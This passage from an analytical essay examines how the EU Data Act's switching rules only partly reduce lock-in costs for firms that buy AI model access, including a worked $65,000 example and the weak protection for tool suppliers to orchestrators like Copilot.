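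The rules would remove only part of the cost of switching for a firm that buys model access. The Act lets customers export their input and output data, but not assets that are the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. Gauci concludes that it gives no access to model weights. Software providers must offer open interfaces, but only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers, must help a customer achieve equivalent performance after the move. Suppose a legal AI firm would have to spend $60,000 adapting its prompts and $5,000 on export fees. Its supplier could extract up to $65,000, and the ban on fees would reduce that to $60,000.

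The rules also depend on the customer choosing to leave. The recital included in *Switching between data processing services*, an annotated edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman, calls switching "a customer-driven operation". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the rules do not protect customers whose provider stops serving them. The switching provisions also do not freeze prices while a customer prepares to move.

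They probably give a vertical firm even less protection against an orchestrator. A firm that supplies a tool to Copilot isn't buying computing from Microsoft through that arrangement, so it may not count as a customer. The law firm that uses Copilot may have a right to export its own data, but that right wouldn't transfer the tool's ranking or oblige another orchestrator to recognise the tool's record of completed work.
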